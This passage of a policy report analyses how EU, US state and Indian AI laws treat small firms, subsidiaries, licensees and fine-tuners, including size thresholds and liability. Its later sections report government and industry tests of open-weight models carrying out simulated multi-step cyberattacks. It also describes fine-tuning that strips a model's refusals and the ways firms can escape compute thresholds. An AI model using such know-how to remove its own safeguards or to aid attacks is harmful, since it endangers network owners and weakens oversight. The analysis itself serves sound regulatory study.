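| Security company, 12 staff | No model duties (compute) or high-risk duties (use) | Privacy duties from May 2027, five of which the government could lift (size) | Probably no frontier duties (role and compute) |
| Companion app, 20 staff | Must tell users they are talking to an AI (use); no model duties (role); lower maximum fines (size) | The same privacy duties, including a parent's consent for children's data | Chatbot duties in California and, from 2027, Colorado (role); no frontier duties (role) |
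| Lab with a frontier model and no revenue | All duties for models with systemic risk (compute) | Privacy duties only | Basic frontier duties (compute); no safety framework, audit or main fines (size) |
| Subsidiary holding a large lab's model | Probably the same model duties as the lab above (role and compute); no small-firm relief (size of the group) | Privacy duties; probably not a start-up (origin) | No frontier duties if it only received the model (role); the parent keeps its own |

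A firm's size removes a duty aimed at dangerous capabilities in only one of these twelve combinations, that of the lab without revenue under the US state laws.

### The fine-tuner and the companion app

If the security company had 12,000 staff, it would probably still fall outside the model rules, like the bank that fine-tuned the same model. It would lose its lower ceiling on EU fines and could not qualify as an Indian start-up, but neither change would affect what its model can do.

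The companion app firm has duties because it offers a chatbot to the public. In the EU it is the provider of the app but not of the model. It must design the app so that users know they are talking to an AI, and the Act prohibits it from exploiting children's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm. If the app guesses users' feelings from their voice or face, it is also an emotion recognition system, a high-risk use that will be subject to the heavier duties from December 2027. Guessing feelings from typed messages doesn't count, because the definition requires biometric data.

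In the US, the app firm has duties under the chatbot laws but not the frontier laws, and that would be true even if it had 20,000 staff. The lab's safeguards determine whether the app's users could get help with a weapon.

### A frontier model without revenue

Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the 150-person lab is a frontier developer because of the compute it used, but not a large one. It only has to publish basic facts about a new model, which do not include whether it tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If it publishes nothing, the fines in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) do not apply to it.

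The lab has even fewer duties if it keeps the model to itself. A developer has to provide the basic facts only when it makes a model available to a third party, and only large developers have to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. The lab could therefore use its model to trade on financial markets or speed up its own research without telling anyone, though it would still have to report a critical safety incident.

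New York nearly enacted a law that would have covered this lab in full. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. At the round prices used earlier, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $167 million, so the lab would have qualified even with no revenue.

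That version also treated a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. The lab would have needed a written safety protocol before using the model on financial markets, and could not have used it there if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the $500 million revenue test instead, with lower fines and no ban on deployments that create an unreasonable risk.

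If the same lab supplies its model in the EU, it has all the duties for models with systemic risk, and its lack of turnover does not lower the maximum fine. A lab that kept its model in-house would mostly escape the EU duties too, since they apply to those who supply models to others.

### A model moved to a subsidiary

Suppose a large lab with 3,000 staff and $4 billion in revenue sets up the 40-person subsidiary, keeps all its shares and moves a finished frontier model to it. All three states add affiliates' revenue to a developer's own, and the Illinois law as enacted (Public Act 104-0538) defines an affiliate in the same words as the other two.

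The subsidiary is not a frontier developer, large or otherwise, because it did not train the model. The affiliate rule combines affiliates' revenue but not their training, so the parent's $4 billion in revenue does not change the subsidiary's status.

The parent remains a large frontier developer because it trained the model. But its framework and incident reports must cover "its" frontier models, and it could argue that this model now belongs to another company. That argument would probably fail while the parent owns the subsidiary. The New York and Illinois texts both define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so a court could treat the two companies as one developer. SB 53 has no such definition, so a California court would need another basis for treating them as one.

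A subsidiary that trains the next model itself clearly becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run intended to pass 10^26 FLOP, and the parent's revenue makes it a large one on the same day. The affiliate rule therefore works well against a lab that moves its training to a subsidiary, but less well against one that moves only a finished model.

The EU rules depend less on who trained the model. A provider can have someone else develop its model, so a subsidiary that supplied the model under its own name would probably be the provider. It would then have all the duties for models with systemic risk, however few people it employed.

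### How each regime counts a group

The EU's definition of an SME comes from Commission Recommendation 2003/361, which sorts related companies by how closely they are tied:

- Two firms are linked if one controls the other, usually through a majority of the votes. Each must add all of the other's staff, turnover and assets to its own.
- They are partners if one holds at least 25% of the other without controlling it. Each then adds a share of the other's figures that matches the stake.
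- Below 25%, a firm normally adds nothing.

Venture capital companies, universities and some other investors can hold up to half of a firm without becoming its partners, as long as they do not control it. The small mid-cap definition uses the same rules for counting groups.

The US state laws test only for control. They set no percentage, and they count either all of an affiliate's revenue or none of it. The table shows what happens if the large lab sells part of its subsidiary, assuming the subsidiary has already trained its own frontier model.

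| Stake the lab keeps | Staff who count in the EU | Lab's revenue that counts in the US states |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 + 3,000 = 3,040 | All $4 billion |
| 30% | 40 + 900 = 940 | All or none, depending on control |
| 24% | 40 | Probably none |

With a 30% stake, the lab might also have a seat on the subsidiary's board and a veto over its budget. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that amounts to control.

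In the EU, a subsidiary too big for either size class would become an SME if the lab cut its stake from 30% to 24% and the subsidiary's own finances were small enough. It would gain little, because its model duties would stay the same apart from simpler ways to comply with the Code of Practice, and the shorter forms and lower fines concern other parts of the Act. In the US states, by contrast, a subsidiary with little revenue of its own would no longer need a safety framework once the lab gave up control.

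The partner rule also counts investors that the US test leaves out. If a cloud company with 10,000 staff held 30% of the 150-person lab, the EU would count 3,150 staff and the lab would get no small-firm relief. In California, the cloud company's revenue would count only if the company controlled the lab.

India does not add together the sizes of companies in a group in this way. Its start-up criteria limit a company's age and turnover. In 2019 the government set the limits at ten years from incorporation and 1 billion rupees in any financial year, and it can revise them by notice. The limits matter little for spin-offs, because a business formed by splitting up an existing one is excluded whatever its age or size. A company that only receives a model might argue that no business was split. For now, only a possible exemption from five privacy duties is at stake.

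### Companies sold, staff who leave and independent licensees

Rules that count a parent's revenue apply to a subsidiary only while it belongs to the group. If the large lab sold the whole subsidiary to unrelated investors in February 2027, the subsidiary would still be a frontier developer because it trained a frontier model, but it would no longer have a parent whose revenue counts. If it earned little itself, it would have only the basic duties, even though the sale had not changed its model's capabilities.

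The attorney general could object that the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, when the two companies were still affiliates. The laws do not specify when companies must be affiliated, so the sale might affect the test at once or only from the following January.

India's rule is better suited to this case because it depends on how a company was formed rather than who owns it now. A business formed by splitting an existing one still does not count as a start-up after it is sold.

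Under the US state laws, a firm that buys a model without buying the company that trained it is not a frontier developer, even if it is a bank with $10 billion in revenue, because it has trained nothing. The sale counts as a deployment by the seller, which must publish a report on the model if it is new, including summaries of its risk assessments if the seller is large. But handing over a model mainly so that the recipient can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, and a sale to a buyer that plans to train the model further might fit this exception. After the sale, it is unclear whether anyone has to monitor the model for safety incidents. A large buyer would benefit from this gap as much as a small one, so the gap comes from the test of a firm's role rather than the size thresholds.

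The EU's wording also fits poorly when a finished model is sold, because a buyer that supplies it under its own name has neither developed it nor, in the ordinary sense, had it developed. Under Article 25, a firm that puts its own name on an existing high-risk system becomes its provider, but the article does not cover general-purpose models.

A firm founded by a lab's former staff is neither an affiliate nor a linked enterprise of the lab, unless the same people or companies control both. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic this way in 2021. Such a firm starts with its founders' knowledge but not the old employer's weights, so it has to train its own model or fine-tune an open one. If it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it becomes a frontier developer. It would be hard to call founding such a firm evasion, and a rule that added the former employer's revenue to the new firm's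 would penalise people for changing jobs.

An independent licensee leaves a bigger gap because it receives the model's weights. A lab might license a frontier model to an unrelated company with 25 staff, which runs it on its own servers and sells access. The lab has deployed the model, and if the lab is large, its framework must address the risks. The licensee has no duties under the state frontier laws. Whether anyone filters requests or reads the logs depends on the licence contract and on whether the lab checks that the licensee complies.

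### The delay from using last year's revenue

A newly sold company benefits most from the rule that only the previous year's revenue counts. If the subsidiary earns $900 million between its sale in February 2027 and the end of that year, and its former parent's revenue no longer counts, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. Until then, it would have ten months to release models with only the basic report. In Illinois, its first audit would not be due until the end of March 2028, because the state gives a developer 90 days after it first qualifies as large.

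In the EU, a firm that outgrows the SME ceilings also normally keeps its SME status until it has exceeded them for two consecutive accounting years. This delay has a smaller effect because SME status changes few duties.

A law can avoid the delay by counting planned spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The law would then cover a lab as soon as it approved a budget above that amount. It would also cover the 150-person lab without revenue if that lab spent that much.

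Under an early draft of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, anyone who set out to train a model that would make them a large developer would have had to write a safety protocol and send the state a copy before starting. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 did not include this duty.

### Clauses that New York dropped

Under the June 2025 version of RAISE, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer and took on all the duties, regardless of its revenue or spending. A 30-person buyer would have needed the same safety protocol as the lab that sold the model.

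A seller that kept some rights, such as the right to keep using the model, would have remained the large developer, so either the buyer or the seller would always have had the duties. Under an ordinary licence, the clause would have left the duties with the lab rather than the licensee.

The 2026 amendment removed the clause. The remaining rule requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement with the regulator whenever ownership of a frontier model changes hands. The New York State Senate text does not require the statement to name the buyer, but the regulator can ask for more information on the form, so it could require the buyer's name. The regulator would then know who owned the model, but the buyer would still have no duties.

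Privately held developers must also list anyone who held 5% or more of them or their predecessors in the past five years. This could reveal a spin-off's former parent, but only if the spin-off is large enough to have to file.

The amendments to RAISE also removed a clause on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it has similar abilities. In the June 2025 version, a model distilled from a frontier model was also a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. At the round prices, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/28 of the usual threshold of 10^26. Under the amended law, a distilled model is a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 FLOP, at least on the natural reading, which does not count the larger model's compute toward the distilled model's total.

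This loss matters less for small firms than it may seem. A firm that spent $6 million distilling a frontier model would have made a frontier model in the legal sense, but the duties applied only to large developers, and the firm would have been far below the $100 million spending threshold for that category. Gluck also notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the high spending threshold narrowed the clause's reach.

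The clause would mainly have covered the small, cheap models that large labs sell alongside their best ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 model in mathematics and coding but probably did not pass 10^26 FLOP. A large lab's framework now has to cover its frontier models, which do not include distilled models below the threshold.

The early draft also required courts, in some cases, to disregard the legal separation between affiliated companies and hold all of them liable. This applied if the companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability, and if that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. The legislature dropped this clause before passing the bill in June 2025. The clause would have reached only affiliates, so a lab could have escaped it by selling a subsidiary outright.

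### Whether labs would divide themselves to stay below a threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan want laws to target large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses, so they have to answer the objection that a company can be divided. A lab could set up several companies and share out its research spending so that none of them passed the threshold. They reply that US law already has ways to deal with this:

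- Courts can "pierce the veil" of a company, making its owners answer for its debts when it is little more than a front.
- Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- Labour law can treat companies as a single employer if they share things like management and operations.
- Banking regulators look at who controls a group of companies.

They add that these methods should work even better for AI, because only about five to ten US firms are at the frontier and it would be obvious if one of them tried to split up.

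This is convincing for a lab that splits itself up but keeps control of the parts. A regulator that knows every frontier lab by name would notice if one of them became six companies with the same managers. The simplest kind of split would also be pointless under the state laws, which add up affiliates' revenue without requiring proof of bad faith.

The reply is weaker for companies that really are separate. All four methods depend on a connection between companies, such as shared control or mingled finances, and an independent buyer or licensee may have none. Having a small number of firms also would not help a regulator notice a problem further down the chain, where thousands of companies fine-tune models and nobody keeps a list of them.

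A lab would also need a reason to split. To escape the affiliate rule, it must give up control of a company with a valuable model. In California, it would then avoid having to publish a framework and file some reports, along with the risk of fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is not worth it for a lab with billions in revenue. Avoiding liability for a disaster is a stronger motive, and seems to have led firms in some other hazardous industries to move risky work into small companies.

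Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss splitting as something labs might attempt, but they don't name any lab that has done it. California's law has been in force only since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's have not taken effect yet, so labs have had little time to respond to the $500 million threshold.

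## Arguments for and against exempting by size

The main economic argument for exempting small firms is that part of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. Every firm has to find out what the law requires and set up a procedure, whether it has ten customers or ten million. Bradford (2004), in *Does Size Matter?*, gives the cost of a rule as:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost

Only the variable cost depends on the firm's size, so a large firm can spread the fixed cost more thinly.

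Suppose a law requires companies that offer AI apps to check for dangerous misuse. Designing the checks costs $100,000 a year, and running them costs $10 per customer. A company with 1,000 customers pays $110,000, or $110 per customer. One with a million customers pays $10.1 million, but only $10.10 per customer. The small company has to charge more, earn less or close, and if it closes, the large one loses a competitor. *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, links 10% more regulatory restrictions in an industry to about 0.5% fewer small firms, with no similar change for large ones.

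Bradford, a law professor, starts with a rule that is worth having when it applies to every firm, and asks whether it is worth applying to the smallest ones. He thinks the benefits of a rule generally grow in proportion to a firm's size. If the checks prevent $30 of harm per customer, they break even at 5,000 customers, where costs and benefits both come to $150,000. The company with 1,000 customers would spend $110,000 to prevent $30,000 of harm, so society would be better off exempting it.

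Bradford's model supports exemptions under every assumption he builds into it. He finds the case for them less clear in practice, partly because exemptions also have costs. Firms can also reduce the fixed cost of compliance by buying it from a specialist, as small US employers do when they buy standard pension plans. If a testing company sold the same misuse checks to hundreds of app companies, there would be less reason to exempt those app companies.

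The argument for exempting small firms is weakest where harm does not grow with the size of the firm. An app with few customers can still help one of them attack a hospital's network, whereas an employer with few applicants can treat only a few people unfairly. Kaplow points out in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that exempt firms may cause more than their share of harm, both because they are exempt and because the exemption shifts harmful activity to them. For example, an attacker has good reason to choose an AI tool that nobody monitors.

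If the checks at the company with 1,000 customers removed a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million attack, they would be worth $500,000 a year, more than four times their cost. They would be worth much less if the attacker could switch to another exempt company. The benefit of requiring checks at one small firm therefore depends on whether the law also covers the others.

### When a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes

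An exempt firm still has some reason to be careful, because the people it harms may sue. But they cannot collect more than the firm has, a limit economists call the judgment-proof problem. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a firm unable to pay in full for the harm it causes has too little reason to take care or buy liability insurance, and too much reason to take on risky work.

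Suppose the twelve-person security company has $1 million in assets. Its fine-tuned model has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage to other people. Tests costing $200,000 a year would lower that chance to 0.5%. The table compares this company with one that has the same model but $10 billion in assets, assuming that courts would always hold either company liable for the damage.

| | Assets of $1 million | Assets of $10 billion |
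|---|---|---|
| Expected harm that the tests prevent | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Expected damages that the tests save the company | $15,000 | $750,000 |
| Cost of the tests | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Does testing pay for the company? | No | Yes |

In both cases, the tests benefit society more than they cost, but the small company would lose money on them. It would need assets of about $13 million for testing to be worth the money. Higher damages or an added fine would not change this, because the company cannot lose more than its $1 million.

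The example leaves out some reasons a firm has to be careful, such as its founders' reputations and the profits they hope to make later. A start-up that is about to run out of money has less of either to lose.

Large firms can be judgment-proof too. An attack that did $100 billion of damage would bankrupt the company with $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives even that company too little reason to prevent such an attack. Liability is a weak incentive for almost any AI developer to prevent the worst catastrophes. A firm's size matters more for harms like the $50 million of damage in the example, which only a large company could pay for.

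The fixed-cost argument and the judgment-proof problem can both apply to the same firm. The tests would cost the security company a fifth of its assets each year, and without a legal duty it would have no financial reason to run them. A lawmaker who accepts both points could keep the duty and reduce its fixed cost, for example by paying for tests that many small firms can share. The lawmaker could also require insurance, since an insurer that has to pay for the damage has a reason to ask about testing.

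### Regulating large developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would exempt small firms by applying the law only to companies that spend heavily on AI. A threshold as high as $1 billion a year, their example, would avoid burdening start-ups and let regulators, who have little time and technical expertise, concentrate on a few companies.

They argue that much of the risk lies outside any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or run dozens of small models together as one powerful system. Duties that apply only to a model above a compute threshold would not cover these risks. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure of process can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a medicine does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does after shipping it.

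This approach also avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because a large developer would report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found in any of its models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating only the largest developers may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread, so that models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary then, but write that they "do not have any very good answer" for everyone else. A separate law could cover smaller firms if only a few had such models, but if many did, governments might have to restrict who can possess or use them, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They most firmly support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure against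 misuse of AI.

This argument for exempting small firms holds only as long as the most dangerous capabilities stay with companies that spend enormous sums. But a firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model can acquire many of a large developer's capabilities while spending little.

### Whether revenue has anything to do with risk

Neil Chilson, a US technology policy analyst, criticised California's revenue threshold in *More on SB 53* (2025), before the bill passed. He argues that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it", so the developer's revenue is irrelevant if legislators are worried about what the model can do.

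Chilson sees a practical case for the exemption. Compliance is expensive, and sparing smaller firms may stop the law from protecting established ones and encourage newcomers to attempt large training runs. But he warns that thresholds discourage firms from growing past them and that large buyers may outsource regulated work to exempt firms.

California's law allows this kind of outsourcing. A large bank that trained its own frontier model would need a safety framework, but if it licensed a model from a lab with revenue of $300 million, neither company would need a framework. If the supplier were a large lab, that lab would need one, so outsourcing avoids the duty only when the supplier is exempt.

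Few such suppliers exist now, but their number could grow. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado, 2026) cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Some of the later models will probably come from companies that earn less than $500 million.

Chilson thinks the risks are small and that SB 53's burdens outweigh its benefits for companies of every size. His argument shows that the exemption fits badly with the law's stated purpose, but lawmakers could fix this by covering small developers or by exempting large ones too. Someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously would choose the first, and Chilson would presumably choose the second.

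### Choosing a threshold to fit the aim

In their report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues recommend first identifying a law's purpose, then choosing a threshold that measures it as directly as possible. The table pairs their recommendations with their examples from other fields.

| Aim of the law | Threshold that fits | Similar rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage start-ups | Staff or revenue | A US wage law excuses businesses with revenue under $500,000 from some record-keeping |
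| Prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities | Results of tests on the model | Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Prevent disruption on a large scale | Number of users, or how they use the model | Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties |

By this logic, revenue is a good test for a law meant to help start-ups but a poor one for a law meant to reduce the risk of biological weapons. SB 53 has both aims, so it is not surprising that its heavier duties depend on revenue as well as compute.

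Bommasani and colleagues would use compute only as an easily applied first filter, to find developers that deserve a closer look. They also want lawmakers to be able to replace a measure that has stopped working, not just adjust its threshold. Their doubts about company-level thresholds concern customary measures such as head count, which ignore how AI companies differ from others. That criticism applies less to Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which measures spending on AI.

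Maldonado would go further and have Congress ask the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for a capability-based definition that changes with the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a danger in making a law's coverage depend on findings about capabilities. A lab would take on new duties if it tested its model and learned that the model could help make a weapon, but it could avoid them by not testing. Small labs with little money for testing would have even more reason not to test.

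Outside testers could solve that problem, but they would need a way to decide which models to test first. They could use compute to choose among newly trained models, as Bommasani and colleagues suggest, but this would miss the security company, whose fine-tuning cost less than $60 at the prices used earlier. Bommasani and colleagues mention only in a footnote that firms modifying a model may need different duties from its original developer.

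### Four remedies for downstream risk

Williams and colleagues discuss downstream developers in detail and compare three approaches. Lawmakers could regulate these developers, make upstream developers limit the risk, or rely on liability and voluntary guidance.

Williams and colleagues list a minimum number of employees as one possible condition for regulating downstream developers, which would exempt small firms. Their own proposal has no size test. It would cover only modifications of models that the law already regulates. It would apply only if the downstream developer had knowingly weakened the safeguards significantly or had another reason to believe that the risk had become unacceptable, such as a warning from the upstream developer. The downstream developer would then have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective measures.

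This rule would cover the security company if it deliberately removed its model's refusals to write attack code. If training on harmless data accidentally weakened those refusals and the company never checked, the rule might not apply. Enforcement is the larger difficulty. A regulator would have to watch thousands of firms, and some would ignore the law because they could not afford to comply or did not expect anyone to notice. There may also be too few experts to write and review safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

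Upstream developers are easier to supervise because there are few of them. A law could require them to vet customers before allowing fine-tuning, watch for training on weapons data, and leave a safety margin for changes customers are likely to make. It could also require extra checks on any fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the original compute, although this would miss small but dangerous changes. Many upstream developers say they already do some of these things.

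Much of this becomes impractical once people can download a model's weights. Even with a closed model, an upstream developer might ban useful modifications to protect itself, or keep its customers' conversations for long periods to monitor them. If a downstream developer made a dangerous change anyway, the regulator might have no power over that developer.

Liability does not require a list of forbidden changes, so it can cover risks that nobody foresaw. Voluntary guidance could support it, since a court might consult the guidance when deciding whether a firm had taken reasonable care. But guidance will not stop someone who means to cause harm. Liability is also weakest for the small firms that a size exemption would release from other duties, because they may be unable to pay damages (the judgment-proof problem).

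Williams and colleagues would combine the three. They recommend that policymakers issue guidance, cover modification risks in any law on upstream developers, and add duties for some downstream developers if modified models cause enough harm. Waiting for harm before adding those duties makes sense for frequent, limited harms such as deepfakes, but it is riskier for biological weapons, because the first clear evidence might be a disaster.

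In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg (2025) suggest dividing testing under EU law between upstream and downstream developers. The upstream developer would test the original model for general use. The downstream developer would run the same tests on its modified version and also test it for its intended use. If only the modified version failed, the downstream developer would be responsible.

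They would keep the EU's one-third compute rule but add a "consequence scan", a structured look at whom a change could harm and how. A downstream developer would take on a model provider's duties if it crossed the compute threshold or if the scan found a major new risk. Fine-tuning on a manufacturer's carefully chosen data would usually raise no concern, but changing a model's weights to remove its safeguards would raise concern even if it took very little compute. In the longer term, they want downstream developers to have an intermediate set of duties, between a model provider's full set and none.

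Small firms would get relief rather than an exemption, in that they could rely on the scan, codes of conduct and ready-made forms but would remain as liable for harm as anyone else. Hacker and Holweg expect the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, to treat a firm that substantially modifies a model as its manufacturer. The directive makes it easier for victims to prove their case, but covers only death, injury and damage to consumers' property or data. A web shop that lost business after a break-in would probably have to rely on other national law.

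The scan is a much better test of danger than compute, but it largely lets the firm that would bear the duties decide whether they apply. New York's earlier AI rule, which let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, is a discouraging precedent. Comparing the two versions of a model could also put too much blame on the downstream developer. If the original refuses to help with a weapon and the modified version agrees, the fine-tuning would seem to be the cause, even though the upstream developer created the underlying ability.

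### How the remedies work on each route

The table shows whether the four remedies and Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would each address the three routes by which risk could pass through small firms.

| Remedy | Fine-tuners | Wrappers | Spin-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on downstream developers | Covers known dangerous changes, if the regulator can find them | Covers those that modify how the model works, for example with scaffolding | Covers a company that modifies the model, but not one that only receives it |
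| Duties on upstream developers | Useful through an API, weak for open weights | Useful while requests pass through the developer's servers | Weak if the new company holds the weights and owes no upstream duties |
| Liability and guidance | Weak if the firm has few assets | Weak if the firm has few assets | Weak if the parent keeps the money |
| Shared compliance | Covers dangerous changes, if the firm scans honestly | Usually adds no model duties, unless the scan finds a major risk | Covers modified and distilled models; unclear for an unchanged one |
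| Spending threshold | Misses nearly all of them | Misses nearly all of them | Covers a company that spends enough itself, or with its parent if the law counts them together |

Wrappers are the easiest to deal with upstream. If a thousand apps send requests to one developer, a filter on its servers protects all of them. Hacker and Holweg make a similar economic argument for putting duties on the original developer, which can usually prevent harm more cheaply than the many firms that build on its model. A five-person app company might not know how to test for biological risks, and this approach would not require it to. The company would still decide which tools its app can use, so the upstream developer could not control everything.

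Hacker and Holweg partly address the problem of a finished model being transferred to a spin-off. They argue that a company that puts its own name on a general-purpose model should become its provider, as a company that rebrands a high-risk system does. This would cover a 40-person subsidiary that sold its parent's model as its own. But they would exempt a company that uses a made-up name that doesn't suggest it helped develop the model, so a well-advised spin-off could avoid the rule.

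Fine-tuners of open-weight models are the hardest case. The upstream developer can no longer monitor them, many could not pay damages for serious harm, and they spend far too little to meet a threshold meant for large labs. A security company that fine-tunes such a model has customers and a reputation to protect, so it would probably comply with direct duties. Those duties would do little to stop an anonymous person who downloads the same model and removes its safeguards at home, and a small-firm exemption would make no difference in that case.

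## Experiments on what a small developer can do with another firm's model

A small firm can download a model that is good at cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 were roughly as good at hacking as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. People can use a closed model only through its developer's servers.

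### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

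AISI also let the models attack a simulated company network on their own. The whole attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. The network had no defenders, so the test gives little evidence about attacks on a well-protected company.

At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on this network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A small firm could pay for hundreds of such runs.

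The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. But its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. On a test of building exploits (working attacks) from known flaws in a browser engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April 2026, scored 57%.

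The size of the lag also depends on the test. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) bases its four-month figure on a general capability index from Epoch AI. For cyber alone, Epoch's researchers estimate that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, is six to seven months behind (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public but eight to ten months where they are private. One plausible reason is that public questions end up in training data. If so, the shorter estimates understate the lag.

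These models may also fall below the laws' compute thresholds. The data behind Edwards and Emberson's index include a training compute estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. That is just over half the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a seventeenth of the US states' threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 scores far lower on the index, though it took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than three times as much as Kimi K2.5.

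Z.ai would escape the heavier US state duties even if it passed the compute threshold, because its 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to CAISI. So a small firm that downloads a model like Z.ai's may be getting it from a developer that never had to assess catastrophic risks. In that case, the model may have no legally required safeguards for the small firm to lose.

### What further training adds

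GLM-5.3 is a recent example of how much training can add to a finished model. Z.ai announced it in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. The two models share a base model, and "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the main run, according to a Z.ai statement quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code.

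The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

GLM-5.2's weights were public, so another company could have started from the same model. The EU would not have counted that company as the new model's provider if its extra training had used less than a third of the original model's training compute. But this isn't a test of a small developer. Z.ai was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI, and it knew its own model well, so a twelve-person company would probably have achieved much less.

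Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, try to work out how much fine-tuning it takes to improve a model's general abilities. They start from published measurements of how a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. The error is roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.15, and it varies by about 1% by chance, so they treat a fall of 2% as the smallest reliable improvement:

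required compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original

That is 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. They recommend that laws count fine-tuning towards a compute threshold once it adds more than 15%. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the EU example, 15% is about 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost around $1.3 million at the same round prices. The twelve-person security company's fine-tuning used less than a twenty-thousandth of that compute.

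But the calculation is about general ability, and a firm that wants one skill needs much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos show test scores for three families of models fine-tuned with under 10% of the original compute, and the gains were sometimes large, particularly on narrow tasks. They also cite a method that greatly improved results on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. A 15% rule would therefore mainly catch companies that disguise retraining as fine-tuning.

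### Distillation and extra computing at run time

A small firm can also save training compute by having its model learn from a larger one (distillation) or by letting a smaller model work longer on each request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of up to about ten, though individual results vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones, while another model needed a fiftieth of the compute of the model it learned from. A team of six built Orca, which learned from OpenAI's models and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute.

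Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding untrained parameters and training it further. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving in training compute at 20% to 76%.

Using more computing at run time can improve results without changing the model. For instance, a model can make hundreds of attempts at a problem, and software then picks the best one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing per request can make up for about 100 times less training. In mathematics and coding, the gains continue beyond that point, but they require 100,000 to a million times the usual computing.

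The table applies these savings to a model that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP to train, using the round figures for chip speed and price from earlier sections.

| Method | Training compute (FLOP) | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 10^26 | $140 million |
| Enlarging a trained model | 2.4 to 8 × 10^25 | $34 million to $112 million |
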